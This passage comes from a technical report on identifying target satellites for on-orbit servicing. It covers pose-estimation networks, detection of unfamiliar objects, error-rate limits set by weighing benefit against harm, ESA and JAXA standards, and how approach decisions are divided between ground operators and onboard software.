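Hadfield and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy without labelled photographs. Their error score was the rotation error in radians plus the position error as a fraction of the distance. After training on synthetic images alone, their program's score was about 0.20 under both kinds of light. They added 10,000 more varied renderings, then had the program label the laboratory photographs and retrained it on its high-confidence labels. After several rounds, the score fell to 0.047 for lightbox and 0.058 for sunlamp. If all of the error were rotation, it would have fallen from about 11.5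 degrees to about 3.

This kind of adaptation is risky when the object's identity is in doubt. If the camera is pointing at the wrong satellite, each round trains the network to recognise that satellite as the target. *CAD-Free Learning of Spacecraft Pose Estimators via NeRF-Based Augmentations* (2026) goes further and trains from a few real images instead of a computer model. A network trained on pictures of the object in front of the servicer can help the servicer steer, but it can't independently confirm the object's identity. An operator who adapts a network during a mission should keep an unmodified copy for identity checks.

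### The best measured results

In the 2021 SPEED+ competition, TangoUnchained won on the photographs lit by lightboxes and lava1302 won on those lit by a sunlamp. The table compares their average rotation errors with later results.

| System | Lightbox | Sunlamp | Trained with laboratory photographs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TangoUnchained (2022) | 3.19° | 4.30° | Yes |
| lava1302 (2022) | 6.66° | 2.73° | Yes |
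| EagerNet (2023) | 1.75° | 2.66° | No |
| *FastPose-ViT* (2025) | 12.26° | 18.28° | No |
| Church and Nikolian (2026) | 1.17° | 1.56° | No |

*FastPose-ViT* (2025) describes a network that estimates the target's pose directly from an image, without marking points. It was designed for speed, but its errors are about ten times those of the best system.

Church and Nikolian started with a large network that Meta had trained on ordinary images, then adjusted a small part of it using synthetic pictures of Tango. Their best version combines three networks and runs each on four rotated copies of the picture. Its median position error was 2.5 cm for lightbox and 3.4 cm for sunlamp. A one-degree error in orientation shifts the estimated position of a panel tip 1.5 metres from the target's centre by about 2.6 cm, so these figures are close to the accuracy a servicer needs to choose where to grip.

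A few errors were far larger than the average. The best version failed on 13 of the 9,531 photographs, often because they were nearly black or washed out by glare. In many of these failures, the program mistook one side of the nearly symmetrical satellite for the other. Checking whether the calculated distance was plausible caught only one such mistake under each kind of light.

The program's confidence was a better warning. In a simpler version that ran a single network once per picture, typical confidence on the lightbox pictures was 0.92 for correct answers and 0.31 for mirrored ones. Discarding the 2% of pictures with the lowest confidence removed every mirrored answer. A mission would have to test this cutoff on new pictures before using it, as with the confidence threshold that Putman and colleagues suggested.

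Because a real target moves smoothly, a servicer can also filter its estimates across successive pictures. Hadfield and colleagues tested their program on two sequences of 2,371 laboratory pictures each, one of a servicer holding its position and one of a slow approach. When the program judged each picture separately, its average rotation errors were 7.2 and 2.4 degrees. With a filter, both errors fell below one degree. The filter would also steady the estimates for a wrong object, so smooth tracking is not evidence that the servicer has found the right one.

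Small computers can run these networks. Church and Nikolian ran theirs on a commercial module from a family that flew in orbit in 2026. A single pass took about 0.13 seconds at 32 watts, or 0.42 seconds at 11 watts. Either is fast enough for a servicer moving at a few centimetres per second. They did not test the module under radiation.

There are several reasons to expect larger errors in orbit:

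- Church and Nikolian gave their program pictures already cropped in the right place, while Hadfield and colleagues made theirs find the satellite first.
- The photographs show the mock-up from less than ten metres away, long after an operator needs to know what the object is.
- *Event-RGB Fusion for Spacecraft Pose Estimation Under Harsh Lighting* (2025) points out that the makers of SPEED+ removed photographs with severe glare.
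- The mock-up is clean and matches its computer model, unlike a satellite that has spent thirty years in orbit.

Every SPEED+ picture shows the Tango satellite, which is the dataset's greatest limitation for identification. A program could score perfectly on it and still report a confident pose when shown any other satellite.

### How software can notice an unfamiliar object

Out-of-distribution detection measures how different a picture is from the ones used in training. One method compares the network's internal description of the new picture with its descriptions of known pictures of the target. Engineers then set a limit on the difference so that, for example, 95% of a separate set of target pictures fall within it.

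The method then flags about 5% of pictures of the right object, as long as the pictures from orbit resemble those used to set the limit. It doesn't guarantee a rate for wrong objects. Engineers can estimate that rate by testing pictures of other satellites, but the estimate may not hold for a satellite unlike those tested. The method is least reliable in the cases where operators most need it. It can accept a near-identical satellite because it looks familiar, or flag the right target because unusual glare makes it look strange.

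Prediction sets let software name several candidates instead of one, with a stated chance that the right one is among them. Suppose engineers have 199 test pictures of known satellites and want that chance to be at least 95%:

1. For each picture, they subtract from 1 the probability that the software gave to the correct satellite. A high result means the software did badly.
2. They sort the results from lowest to highest and take the 190th as the limit, because 190 is 95% of 200 (the test pictures plus the new one).
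3. For a new picture, the software lists every satellite whose result would be within the limit.

If the limit is 0.7, the software lists every satellite it gives a probability of at least 0.3. For a picture where it gives satellite A 0.55, B 0.35 and C 0.10, it lists "A or B", so the operator knows that the picture isn't enough to identify the satellite.

The guarantee holds only if the new picture comes from the same mix of objects and conditions as the test pictures. It can fail if the test pictures came from a laboratory and the new one comes from orbit. It also fails, as the Applied Physics Laboratory's program does, if the object isn't among the candidates. Thousands of test pictures of five satellites give little evidence about whether the guarantee would hold for a sixth.

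The 95% is also an average over all pictures, so it may not hold for the answers an operator most wants, which name just one satellite. If the software names a single satellite for 20 pictures out of 100, all five expected misses could be among those 20, and a quarter of the single-satellite answers would then be wrong.

Operators can also compare the picture with several 3D models, which should include the expected target, satellites of the same design, known neighbours in orbit and common types of rocket stage. Suppose the expected model's points miss the marked points by an average of 2.1 pixels, a sister satellite's by 2.2 and a rocket stage's by 9. The operator can rule out the rocket stage but still needs another way to tell the two satellites apart.

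This comparison shows only which candidate fits best. It is a reliable way to identify the target only if the right object is among the candidates and all the models are about equally accurate. A damaged target may fit its own drawings worse than it fits those of a sister satellite. Hadfield and colleagues tested the effect of poor models using 19 handheld objects, such as a spatula, and removed each model's surface texture or 20% of its shape. Training with reconstructions from video improved pose scores by an estimated 23.6 points over training with the untextured models and 16.3 points over training with the incomplete ones.

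Someone may also try to deceive the software. Researchers have shown that deliberate changes to an object's appearance can make an image classifier give a wrong label with high confidence. The guarantees above don't cover such deception. An operator can make it harder by also requiring evidence that doesn't come from the images, such as a laser range measurement or the object's orbit history.

### Remora tested navigation with one camera

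Impulse Space's *Starfish Space Completes Autonomous Rendezvous and Proximity Mission in LEO* (2025) disclosed a demonstration called Remora on 15 December 2025. Impulse had put a camera and a separate computer running Starfish Space's software on one of its Mira spacecraft. The software guided that spacecraft to within about 1,250 metres of an older Mira. *Surprise! 2 private spacecraft rendezvous in orbit on newly revealed 'Remora' mission* dates the close approach to late October and says it took several hours.

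The spacecraft used an ordinary optical camera as its only sensor. The software estimated the other spacecraft's relative position from each picture, calculated a path and fired the thrusters, then repeated this with new pictures. Engineers call this closed-loop guidance because each measurement affects the next movement. GeekWire reported that the approach began about 100 km away. Trevor Bennett, a co-founder of Starfish Space, told the site that the spacecraft needed no commands from operators, and that it took its pictures and retreated by itself.

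Remora therefore showed that one camera and onboard software can bring a servicer from about 100 km to just outside the 1 km sphere. A 50-metre error in the estimated range would probably be harmless at that distance but could cause a collision during the final approach. Impulse's announcement gives no figures for the navigation error, so outsiders can't judge how much closer the spacecraft could safely have gone.

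The demonstration did not test identification. Impulse owned both spacecraft and knew what the older one looked like, and Impulse's permission for the approach was never in question. Neither company described a test in which the software had to reject a wrong object. The same was true of a follow-up in July 2026, when Impulse brought the Remora spacecraft to within about 200 metres of a third Mira.

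NASA's lost SSPICY spacecraft would have used cameras to navigate near old objects in unknown condition. A future mission could test its identification software safely by giving it pictures of other satellites while the servicer is far from any other object. Engineers would count how often the software mistook one for the target. They should include satellites of the same design as the target, since those are the hardest to reject.

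### Image evidence before a closer approach

The person approving the approach may have to decide in stages, because the most useful details become visible only late in the approach. Suppose the target differs from a sister satellite only by an antenna 30 cm across. With the hypothetical camera, the antenna covers five pixels only once the servicer is within about 340 metres, so approval to enter the 1 km sphere must rest mainly on evidence from the ground. The servicer can photograph the antenna between 340 and 200 metres, before anyone approves entry to the innermost sphere.

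For that approval, the person should receive the following evidence.

| Evidence | What it can rule out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures from several sides and in different light, including the poor ones | The wrong type of object | A satellite of the same design |
| The expected model and its closest rivals, each drawn over the same pictures | Candidates with a different shape | An object that nobody thought to include |
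| Size, calculated from a distance that doesn't depend on the expected model | A larger or smaller object | A satellite of the same size |
| A list of distinguishing features, each marked "seen", "absent" or "hidden" | A sister satellite, if the feature is in view | Parts that have broken off or changed since launch |
| Measured spin beside a recent light curve from the ground | An object that turns differently | An object with a similar spin |
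| The number of pictures the software rejected, with examples | A conclusion based on a few lucky pictures | An error that affects every picture |

"Hidden" and "absent" need separate marks because they call for different decisions. If the antenna is on the far side, the servicer should wait for the target to turn or take pictures from another direction. If the side where the antenna belongs is in full view and the antenna isn't there, the servicer should not move closer until someone has explained why.

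It also helps to know which parts of the object the software relied on. *NeRF-based Visualization of 3D Cues Supporting Data-Driven Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2025) presents a way to visualise the features that a pose network mainly uses. If these are the corners of a standard satellite body, the network's pose estimate doesn't help distinguish the target from other satellites of the same design.

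The pictures may also show that the object still works. If its solar panels turn to follow the Sun, the servicer should stop and the operator should contact the owner again, even if every feature matches the object named in the consent.

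## Setting an acceptable error rate

Catalogue records, ground sensors and onboard cameras reduce the chance of approaching the wrong object, but they can't eliminate it, even together. Anyone who approves an approach therefore needs an estimate of that chance and a limit to compare it with.

### From a classifier's error rate to the chance of a wrong target

The limit applies to the probability, given all the evidence, that the servicer should not approach an object it has accepted as a target. Tests usually measure something else, such as the share of payloads that a classifier labels "debris". Calculating the probability from such a result also requires the base rate, which in this example is the proportion of payloads among the objects being classified.

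In She and colleagues' sample test, a classifier labeled 95% of debris and 5% of payloads as debris. The table applies these rates to three invented populations of 1,000 objects, leaving out rocket bodies.

| Debris | Payloads | Correct "debris" labels | Wrong "debris" labels | Share of "debris" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 855 | 5 | 0.58% |
| 400 | 600 | 380 | 30 | 7.3% |
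| 100 | 900 | 95 | 45 | 32% |

The classifier is the same in every row, and only the mix of objects changes.

These errors concern only the object's type. A payload may be dead, so some of the 30 wrong labels in the middle row might still lead a servicer to a suitable target. But the owners of the 380 correctly labelled objects may not have agreed to an approach.

Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation. It is easiest to use with odds, the number of wrong targets for each right one:

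*odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the target is wrong ÷ chance of the evidence if it is right)*

In the middle row, the odds that an object is a payload rather than debris are 600 to 400, or 1.5, before it is labeled. The chance of a "debris" label is 5% for a payload and 95% for debris, so that label lowers the odds to 1.5 × 5/95, or 0.079. This equals 30 to 380, which gives the same 7.3% probability.

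An operator can then add more evidence, such as a set of onboard pictures. If 90% of right objects and 2% of wrong ones would match the pictures, a match multiplies the odds that the object is the wrong one by 2/90. This lowers them to 0.00175, a probability of about 0.18%. The calculation is valid only if the pictures and the label don't tend to be wrong about the same objects.

The starting odds are the hardest number to find. The share of orbiting objects that are payloads is a poor guide, because a mission doesn't pick its target at random. A better guide would be how often objects that had passed the same earlier checks turned out to be the wrong ones, but so few missions have flown that the operator has to rely partly on judgement.

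Putman and colleagues avoided this problem by having their program treat every satellite that could have reached the orbit as equally likely before it processed the measurements. In the earlier example, a brightness reading was three times as probable for satellite A as for satellite B, so the program gave A 75%. If the orbit history had already made A nine times as likely as B, the same reading would raise A to 96%. If the history had made B nine times as likely, A would reach only 25%. An operator with other evidence therefore shouldn't copy the program's percentage into an approval unadjusted.

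### Deriving a limit from benefit and harm

Let *p* be the probability that the target is wrong, *B* the benefit of approaching the right target, and *C* the harm of approaching a wrong one. The approach gains *B* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *C* with probability *p*, so its average result is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pC*. This is better than staying away only if

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *C*).

If a wrong approach does a thousand times as much harm as a right one does good, the limit is 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%. Every row in the table above has an error rate above that limit, including the one where only 0.58% of the labels are wrong.

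The harm depends on what the servicer does when it arrives. The ratios below are invented, and *B* is the benefit of that step alone.

| Step | Harm if the target is wrong | Highest acceptable chance of a wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection from several kilometres | 10 × *B* | 9.1% |
| Inspection from under 200 metres | 1,000 × *B* | 0.1% |
| Capture | 10,000 × *B* | 0.01% |

From several kilometres away, a mistake may only waste some fuel and embarrass the operator. Close up, the servicer could hit a working satellite, and capturing it could end its mission even if the servicer gripped it perfectly. The error rate allowed in the first row is much too high for a sensitive satellite, because its owner may regard even a distant inspection as hostile.

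Separate error limits for each stage let a mission start with less certainty than it needs at the end. Suppose the chance of a wrong target is 2% when the servicer is several kilometres away, which is low enough for a distant inspection. If the pictures from that inspection are 100 times less likely to come from a wrong object than from the right one, the chance falls to about 0.02%. The servicer may then move in for a close inspection, but the operator needs more evidence before capture.

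An approach that meets the limit is better than no approach, but waiting for more evidence may be better still. With *C* at 1,000 times *B* and a 0.05% chance of a wrong target, going ahead is worth about 0.5*B* on average. Suppose another check would reduce the mission's value by 0.05*B*, catch 90% of wrong targets and turn away 2% of right ones. Running the check first raises the average to about 0.88*B*, so the operator should wait even though the mission already meets the limit.

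Even if each approach meets the limit, the risk across a whole programme can be much higher. If a company makes 50 approaches, each with a 0.1% chance of being wrong, it has about a 5% chance of at least one wrong approach. A licensing authority may want to limit that total risk as well.

The operator shouldn't choose *C* alone, because much of the harm falls on other people. The owner of the wrong satellite loses service, and the operator's government has to answer for it. If the operator would bear only a tenth of the harm, it would set *C* at 100 times *B* instead of 1,000, raising the limit from 0.1% to 1%. The licensing authority is better placed to count everyone's losses.

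### When nobody can put a price on the harm

One objection to this method is that diplomatic harm has no price. Approaching a military satellite by mistake might lead to a private complaint or a confrontation, depending on how tense relations are at the time. Any figure for *C* would be a guess, but putting it in the formula would make it look like a measurement.

That is a good reason not to trust a single value, but a range can still be useful. If officials can say only that *C* is between 100 and 100,000 times *B*, the limit is somewhere between 1% and 0.001%. A mission with a 5% chance of a wrong target exceeds every limit in that range, and one with a 0.0001% chance is below them all. If the chance falls within the range, the formula doesn't give a clear answer, and officials have to make a political judgement.

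The alternative is a fixed prohibition, which no expected benefit can outweigh. Japan's licensing rules contain such conditions. *Japan's Guidelines on a License to Operate a Spacecraft Performing On-Orbit Servicing* (Cabinet Office, Japan, 2021) require consent from a client with the authority to give it and prohibit missions that conflict with the rules the client object's state of registry or licensing authority applies to that object. The study behind the guidelines, summarised in *On the Study Report by the Sub-WG on On-Orbit Servicing* (2021), also called for the operator to notify the state of registry.

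Prohibitions work well when they depend on permission, because someone can check whether a signed consent exists. They work less well when they depend on an object's identity, because an operator told never to approach a working military satellite can misjudge whether the object ahead is one. If the rule required zero chance of such a mistake, no servicer could ever fly.

Officials can also set a maximum probability directly, without estimating *B* or *C*. This avoids an argument over how to value them, but the limit still implies a tradeoff between harm and benefit. If someone thinks the benefit can justify at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a wrong capture, they are treating the harm as about 10,000 times the benefit.

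The two methods work best together. Missing consent or a government objection should stop a mission, whatever the result of the calculation. For missions with consent and no objection, a numerical limit can apply to the chance that the object ahead is not the one that the consent or the review covered.

### How abstention trades missed targets for fewer mistakes

A classifier that must always answer will sometimes guess. If it may abstain, it wrongly accepts fewer objects but also accepts fewer permitted targets. The next table shows an invented case with 9,000 permitted targets and 1,000 objects that a servicer should not approach. The last two columns give the total benefit minus the total harm, with objects that the software doesn't accept counted as zero.

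| Confidence needed to accept | Permitted targets accepted | Wrong objects accepted | Share wrong | Net result if *C* = 100*B* | Net result if *C* = 1,000*B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 8,800 | 80 | 0.90% | 800*B* | −71,200*B* |
| Over 90% | 7,900 | 12 | 0.15% | 6,700*B* | −4,100*B* |
| Over 99% | 5,600 | 2 | 0.04% | 5,400*B* | 3,600*B* |
| Over 99.9% | 1,500 | 0 | 0% | 1,500*B* | 1,500*B* |

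The best cutoff is 90% for the lower harm and 99% for the higher harm, although at 99% the mission misses 3,400 permitted targets. Raising the cutoff to 99.9% prevents the last two mistakes but misses another 4,100 permitted targets, which is too many in either case.

An operator therefore can't take a cutoff from a test meant for another purpose. Putman and colleagues suggested a 90% confidence cutoff, above which about 1% of answers were wrong. That error rate is about ten times the limit for a close inspection in the example above. Their cutoff may suit an analyst updating a catalogue, who can correct a mistake the next day. The operator would need a higher cutoff or more evidence before a close approach.

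The table also slightly understates the value of abstention, because the operator may still be able to resolve a case the software declines by buying another week of telescope observations or passing it to a person. But a person who gets only the declined cases sees the hardest ones, so their error rate will be higher than one measured on ordinary cases.

Abstention helps only when the software's confidence score is low. If the catalogue has swapped the names of two satellites, the software may give a wrong identification a very high score, and raising the confidence cutoff won't prevent the error.

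### Why two checks can be little better than one

Suppose 1% of wrong objects pass a check of the orbit history and 5% pass a check of onboard pictures. Multiplying these rates gives the share that pass both only if passing one check does not make an object more or less likely to pass the other. In that case, out of 10,000 wrong objects, about 100 would pass the orbit check and about 5 of those would also pass the picture check, or 0.05% of the total.

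Multiplying the two error rates assumes that a wrong object that passes one check is no more likely than other wrong objects to pass the other. This could easily be false for sister satellites in neighbouring orbits, which look alike and have similar histories. If all 100 wrong objects that passed the orbit check also passed the picture check, the combined error rate would be 1%, the same as with the orbit check alone.

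Suppose instead that the catalogue is wrong for 50 of the 10,000 objects, and that both checks use its entry to decide what the target should look like and where it should have been. All 50 pass both checks. If the checks are independent for the other 9,950, about 5 of those also pass. The total is about 55, or 0.55%, 11 times the rate the operator calculated.

That difference can decide whether a mission goes ahead. Suppose 40,000 permitted targets go through the same checks as the 10,000 wrong objects, and 36,000 of them pass. With independent errors, 5 of the 36,005 accepted objects are wrong, or 0.014%. With the shared catalogue error, 55 of 36,055 are wrong, or 0.15%. The first figure is well within the 0.1% limit for close inspection, but the second exceeds it.

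A third check with a 5% error rate would remove nearly all of the 5 ordinary mistakes, but if it used the same catalogue entry, it would let through all 50 of the others. However many checks like this were added, the combined error rate could never fall below 0.5%. A check that doesn't depend on the catalogue, such as an identification tag or position data from a twin satellite's owner, could catch many of those 50.

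A test scored against the catalogue, as She and colleagues' was, would miss these errors too.

An operator can look for shared errors by tracing each check back to its sources. For the picture check, it would ask who chose the 3D model, which catalogue number they looked up, and whether the drawings came from the satellite's owner. If two checks depend on the same record, model or person, the operator shouldn't multiply their error rates unless it can show that a mistake in that shared source wouldn't affect both.

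### How many tests support a claimed error rate

An operator may report that its software accepted none of the wrong objects in a test. The strength of this evidence depends on how many wrong objects the test included. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *r* gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate, which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. If the true rate were above this bound, a test with no errors would happen less than 5% of the time.

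| Trials without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 666 | 0.45% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Putman and colleagues used 666 scenarios, a large test for this field. Even if their program had got every one right, the result would only have supported an error rate below 0.45%. Ten flawless missions, an impressive record for a servicing company, would still be compatible with a true error rate of one in four.

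A single error raises the number of trials required. The upper bound on the error rate becomes about 4.7/*n*, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes roughly 4,700 trials instead of 3,000. After fixing the error, an operator needs new cases for a clean test, because it has adjusted the software to the old ones. The same applies if it retrains the network after the test.

The trials also have to include objects that the software should reject, because three thousand pictures of the correct target can't show how often the software would accept the wrong satellite.

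Independence is just as important. Suppose a test uses 300 pictures of each of ten wrong satellites. Results for pictures of the same satellite tend to be similar, so the test provides less information than one picture of each of 3,000 satellites would. To estimate the equivalent number of independent trials, statisticians divide the number of pictures by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of pictures per satellite and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 pictures are equivalent to about 20 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 14%.

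An operator can use fewer trials by testing two checks separately, but it then has to assume that the checks fail independently. If each check gets through 100 trials without an error, the upper bound on each error rate is about 3%, and multiplying the bounds gives 0.09%. This takes 200 trials. To test the combined rate directly, the operator would have to put about 3,000 wrong objects through both checks.

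### Why simulated trials may not count fully

A computer can simulate 30,000 approaches, far more than anyone could arrange in orbit. Simulation is a good substitute for some purposes, because engineers understand how two spacecraft move relative to each other, and they can measure a thruster on the ground and vary its performance from run to run in the simulation.

The 3/*n* rule accounts only for chance variation between simulator runs, not for mistakes in the simulator itself. If the programmers made old insulation too shiny, all 30,000 runs contain that mistake, and running another million wouldn't correct it.

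Suppose there is a 5% chance that the simulator omits something important, and that the software's real error rate would then be 2%. Multiplying the two gives an average error rate of 0.1% from this possibility alone, even if the software never fails in simulation. Running more simulations can't reduce this figure, but comparing the simulator with laboratory tests or flights can, because that may reveal what is missing.

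Simulation is weakest for misidentification because many of the causes aren't physical. A clerk enters the wrong catalogue number, an owner describes the wrong satellite, or trackers swap the names of two objects (a cross-tag). A simulator includes these errors only if someone thought to add them, and its programmers would have to guess how often they happen. An operator could learn more by testing its staff and software on real historical records that include known cross-tags and other swapped labels, mixed with ordinary cases.

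It would be reasonable to count simulated runs in full towards the 3,000 for conditions in which they agree with real tests, and to use the rest only to find faults.

### What agency standards limit

The European Space Agency's space debris standard, *ESSB-ST-U-007* (2023), requires the probability of unintentional contact during proximity operations to be below 1 in 10,000. The body approving the mission can set a lower limit. If the estimated risk rises above 1 in 10,000 during the mission, the operators must manoeuvre to bring it back below that level for the next seven days.

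The standard sets other limits on collision risk. Satellites that can manoeuvre must use a collision probability threshold of less than 1 in 10,000 for each close pass with another object. When a spacecraft or rocket stage releases satellites, the chance of each possible collision among them must stay below 1 in a million for three days.

An ESA verification handbook explains that "unintentional contact" means contact other than the planned docking or berthing, for example outside the intended surfaces or speeds. A servicer that gently captured the wrong satellite in the planned way would probably not count. The limit on unintentional contact therefore covers the risk of hitting the target, but not the risk of choosing the wrong one.

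Even the collision limit has been hard to apply. *Status of ESA Missions Compliance and Evolution of Requirements* (Letizia, de Courson and colleagues, 2026) reported that fewer than half of the assessed satellite projects complied with it. Those projects had not yet reached their preliminary design review, so some may comply later. The standard also does not clearly define the period the collision probability covers or how to calculate that probability, including how to count equipment failures and departures from the planned trajectory.

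The period a limit covers matters because small risks add up. If a servicer makes ten approaches, each with a 0.9 in 10,000 chance of contact, every approach meets a limit of 1 in 10,000. But the chance of contact over the whole mission is about 9 in 10,000, nine times the limit. Letizia and colleagues say that ESA plans to add a confidence interval to the requirement and develop a tool for assessing it, with updated requirements due in 2030.

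Operators show compliance mainly by analysis. ESA's handbook calls for a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers combine the probabilities of those failures with the results of simulated approaches, often running many simulations with random variations. Physical tests complement the analysis, partly by checking that the navigation equipment performs as the simulations assume.

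In its safety standard for servicing missions, *軌道上サービスミッションに係る安全基準* (2019), Japan's space agency, JAXA, requires designs to tolerate one failure instead of setting probability limits. For example, if the servicer misjudges the target's position or orientation, that error alone must not take it into the keep-out zone, a volume around the target that it may enter only with specific authority. One faulty sensor or one recognition error must also not lead to an uncertain capture.

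The recognition rule comes closest to covering misidentification, but in context it concerns whether the target is in the right position for the servicer to grip. JAXA limits the standard's scope to debris from collisions and to damage that would stop a spacecraft from disposing of itself safely. An operator could apply the principle to identification by requiring that no single wrong record could lead to an approach. Two cameras would not meet that requirement if both compared the target with the same mistaken catalogue entry.

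Industry also tends to define safety in terms of debris. In its slides, the spacecraft manufacturer Thales Alenia Space (2023) defines safety for uncrewed proximity operations as not creating debris. Under that definition, a mission would be safe even if the servicer mistakenly photographed another country's military satellite, provided it left without touching it.

Neither ESA's requirements for close proximity operations nor JAXA's servicing standard sets a maximum rate for approaching the wrong object. Japan's licensing conditions cover permission and require go/no-go checks, but the published summary gives no error rate for those checks. For now, a licensing authority that wants such a limit has to set its own.

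### Writing a limit for wrong targets

ESA's method needs only a small change to cover misidentification. Engineers can add a second fault tree that starts with "the servicer approaches an object it should not" and works back to the four possible mistakes, which are about type, identity, status and permission. The chance that at least one happens is no greater than the sum of their individual chances, even if they are not independent, so an operator can divide the overall limit among them.

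For a close inspection with a limit of 0.1%, an invented division might look like this.

| Mistake | Share of the limit | Evidence for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong type | 0.005% | Pictures, size and radar measurements |
| Wrong identity | 0.03% | Orbit history, distinguishing features and any tag |
| Wrong status | 0.05% | Owner's statement and months of observation |
| Wrong permission | 0.01% | Signed consent, registration and government review |
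| Total | 0.095% | |

Each figure is the chance of that mistake after the operator has considered all the evidence. Status gets the largest share because it is so hard to prove that a satellite is dead.

Few operators could support every row with tests. Demonstrating a 0.03% error rate by testing alone would take about 10,000 trials without an error, and no laboratory can test whether an owner is telling the truth. Some figures will therefore be expert judgement, and the application should mark them as such. It should also give the number of independent trials behind each tested figure and list any record that supports more than one row.

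The authority can then see where the claim is weakest. If the identity figure depends on a single catalogue entry, it would be more useful to ask the operator to get position data from the owner of a neighbouring satellite than to ask for another 10,000 simulated approaches.

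## Dividing decisions between people and the spacecraft

The operator has to decide whether an engineer on the ground or software on the servicer applies the limit on wrong targets. Most missions split the steps between the two, so the operator must assign each decision to one or the other.

### Four questions about each decision

An operator can assign a decision by asking four things about it.

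- **Can it be undone?** A servicer that has moved to the wrong waiting orbit can move back, though the fuel is gone. One that has bent a solar panel can't unbend it.
- **How much harm does an error do?** The ratios of harm to benefit in the previous section give a rough measure.
- **How quickly must someone make it?** Choosing a target can take months. Stopping a servicer that is drifting sideways two metres from a rocket stage can't wait a minute.
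- **Who has the better evidence?** The spacecraft measures range and closing speed many times a second, and the ground receives only part of that, late. People on the ground have the consent letter, the owner's statement and the orbit history.

People should make decisions that are harmful to get wrong and hard to undo. The spacecraft should make decisions where an error would do little harm, or where it has better evidence than people do and there is no time to consult them.

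Touching the target can't be undone, but the last check of speed and alignment has to happen seconds beforehand, using measurements that only the spacecraft has. The operator can split decisions like this. A person approves contact in advance, within stated limits, and the spacecraft backs away if it finds any limit broken.

| Decision | Can it be undone? | Harm if wrong | Time available | Better evidence | Who decides |
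|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking candidates | Yes | Small, if a person still approves the target | Weeks | Ground | Software ranks and people review |
| Authorising the target | Only until the servicer acts on it | Very large | Weeks | Ground | A person |
| Departure | Partly, at a cost in fuel | Moderate | Days | Ground | A person |
| First recognition | Yes | Small at first, large if later steps rely on it | Hours | Pictures on board, records on the ground | Software proposes a match and a person confirms it |
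| Entry to the keep-out zone | Usually, by backing out | Large | As long as the servicer can safely wait | Navigation on board, identity on the ground | A person approves, and the spacecraft can still stop |
| Contact | No | Very large | Seconds | Spacecraft | A person sets limits in advance, and the spacecraft checks them |
| Capture | Sometimes | Very large | Seconds to minutes | Spacecraft | A person approves it together with contact, and the spacecraft finishes or releases by preset rules |
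| Withdrawal before contact | Yes | Usually small | Seconds | Spacecraft | Either the spacecraft or a person |

A single approval covers both contact and capture because there may be no safe pause between them. A servicer that has touched a tumbling rocket stage but not gripped it is in a worse position than one that has not touched it.

Operators have the most room to differ on first recognition. With the invented ratios from the previous section, a distant inspection could tolerate a 9.1% chance of a wrong target, so tested software could reasonably confirm the match if no closer approach follows, but not near a sensitive satellite. Asking a person to confirm also protects the mission less than it seems to if that person usually agrees with the software.

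### When a person can decide in time

A person can make a decision only if the answer can reach the servicer before the servicer reaches the boundary where it needs one:

*time to the boundary > wait for contact + review time + command time*

The time to the boundary is the remaining distance divided by the closing speed. Command time covers preparing the command, sending it and confirming that the servicer has received it.

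Suppose a servicer loses contact for 80 minutes when it is 200 metres from the edge of the keep-out zone and closing at 0.1 metres a second. It reaches the edge after about 33 minutes, so nobody can approve or forbid the crossing. If the zone has a radius of 200 metres and the servicer continues in a straight line at the same speed, it reaches the target after about 67 minutes, 13 minutes before contact resumes.

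This servicer needs to stop automatically before the boundary unless it already has a valid approval to cross. If it continued unless told to stop, a failed radio would have the same effect as an approval.

Review time also has to fit the contact schedule. Suppose the servicer is out of contact for 80 minutes, in contact for ten, and then out of contact for another 80. If people take six minutes to review the pictures and two to send the command, the servicer receives it 88 minutes after the first gap began. If the review takes 20 minutes, contact ends before they finish and they must wait for the next pass, so the command arrives after 172 minutes, 84 minutes later than with the six-minute review.

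An operator can change the other terms in the condition, so it shouldn't solve this by hurrying the reviewers. The next table starts from the 200-metre example with a six-minute review.

| Change to the plan | Time to the boundary | Time people need | Can a person decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 minutes | 88 minutes | No |
| Slow to 0.03 metres a second | 111 minutes | 88 minutes | Yes |
| Start 600 metres from the boundary | 100 minutes | 88 minutes | Yes |
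| Use relay satellites that cut the wait to 10 minutes | 33 minutes | 18 minutes | Yes |
| Use the same relays, with a 30-minute review | 33 minutes | 42 minutes | No |
| Wait in an orbit that stays clear of the target for a day | 24 hours | 88 minutes | Yes |

A slower approach needs no new equipment, but it keeps the servicer near the target for longer. It can also use more fuel, because two spacecraft in slightly different orbits don't naturally drift together in a straight line, and the servicer has to keep correcting its path.

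The speed need not be constant. Banker and colleagues describe a safety rule that lowers the maximum speed as the servicer gets closer. Suppose the operator applies such a rule to the distance left before the boundary, so that the limit is 0.02 metres a second plus 0.0004 for every metre remaining. At 200 metres from the boundary, the servicer may travel at 0.1 metres a second. If it follows the limit down, the trip takes (1/0.0004) × ln(0.1/0.02) seconds, or about 67 minutes, which is about twice as long as at a constant 0.1 metres a second. That is still shorter than the 80-minute gap, but it would be ample with relays.

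Relay satellites shorten the wait for contact, but they don't speed up a committee's review. If that review takes 30 minutes, the mission in the table fails the condition even though the servicer is nearly always in contact.

A waiting orbit gives people the most time. The servicer stays on a passively safe path, one that misses the target for a stated period even if the servicer loses all thrust. The reviewers can then ask for more pictures or call the target's owner. Waiting delays the approach, uses some fuel and requires knowing the relative orbit well enough to be sure that it is safe. It is usually worthwhile when the decision is about identity, because the target has often been in the same orbit for decades and will still be there after the review.

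### The case for go/no-go decisions on board

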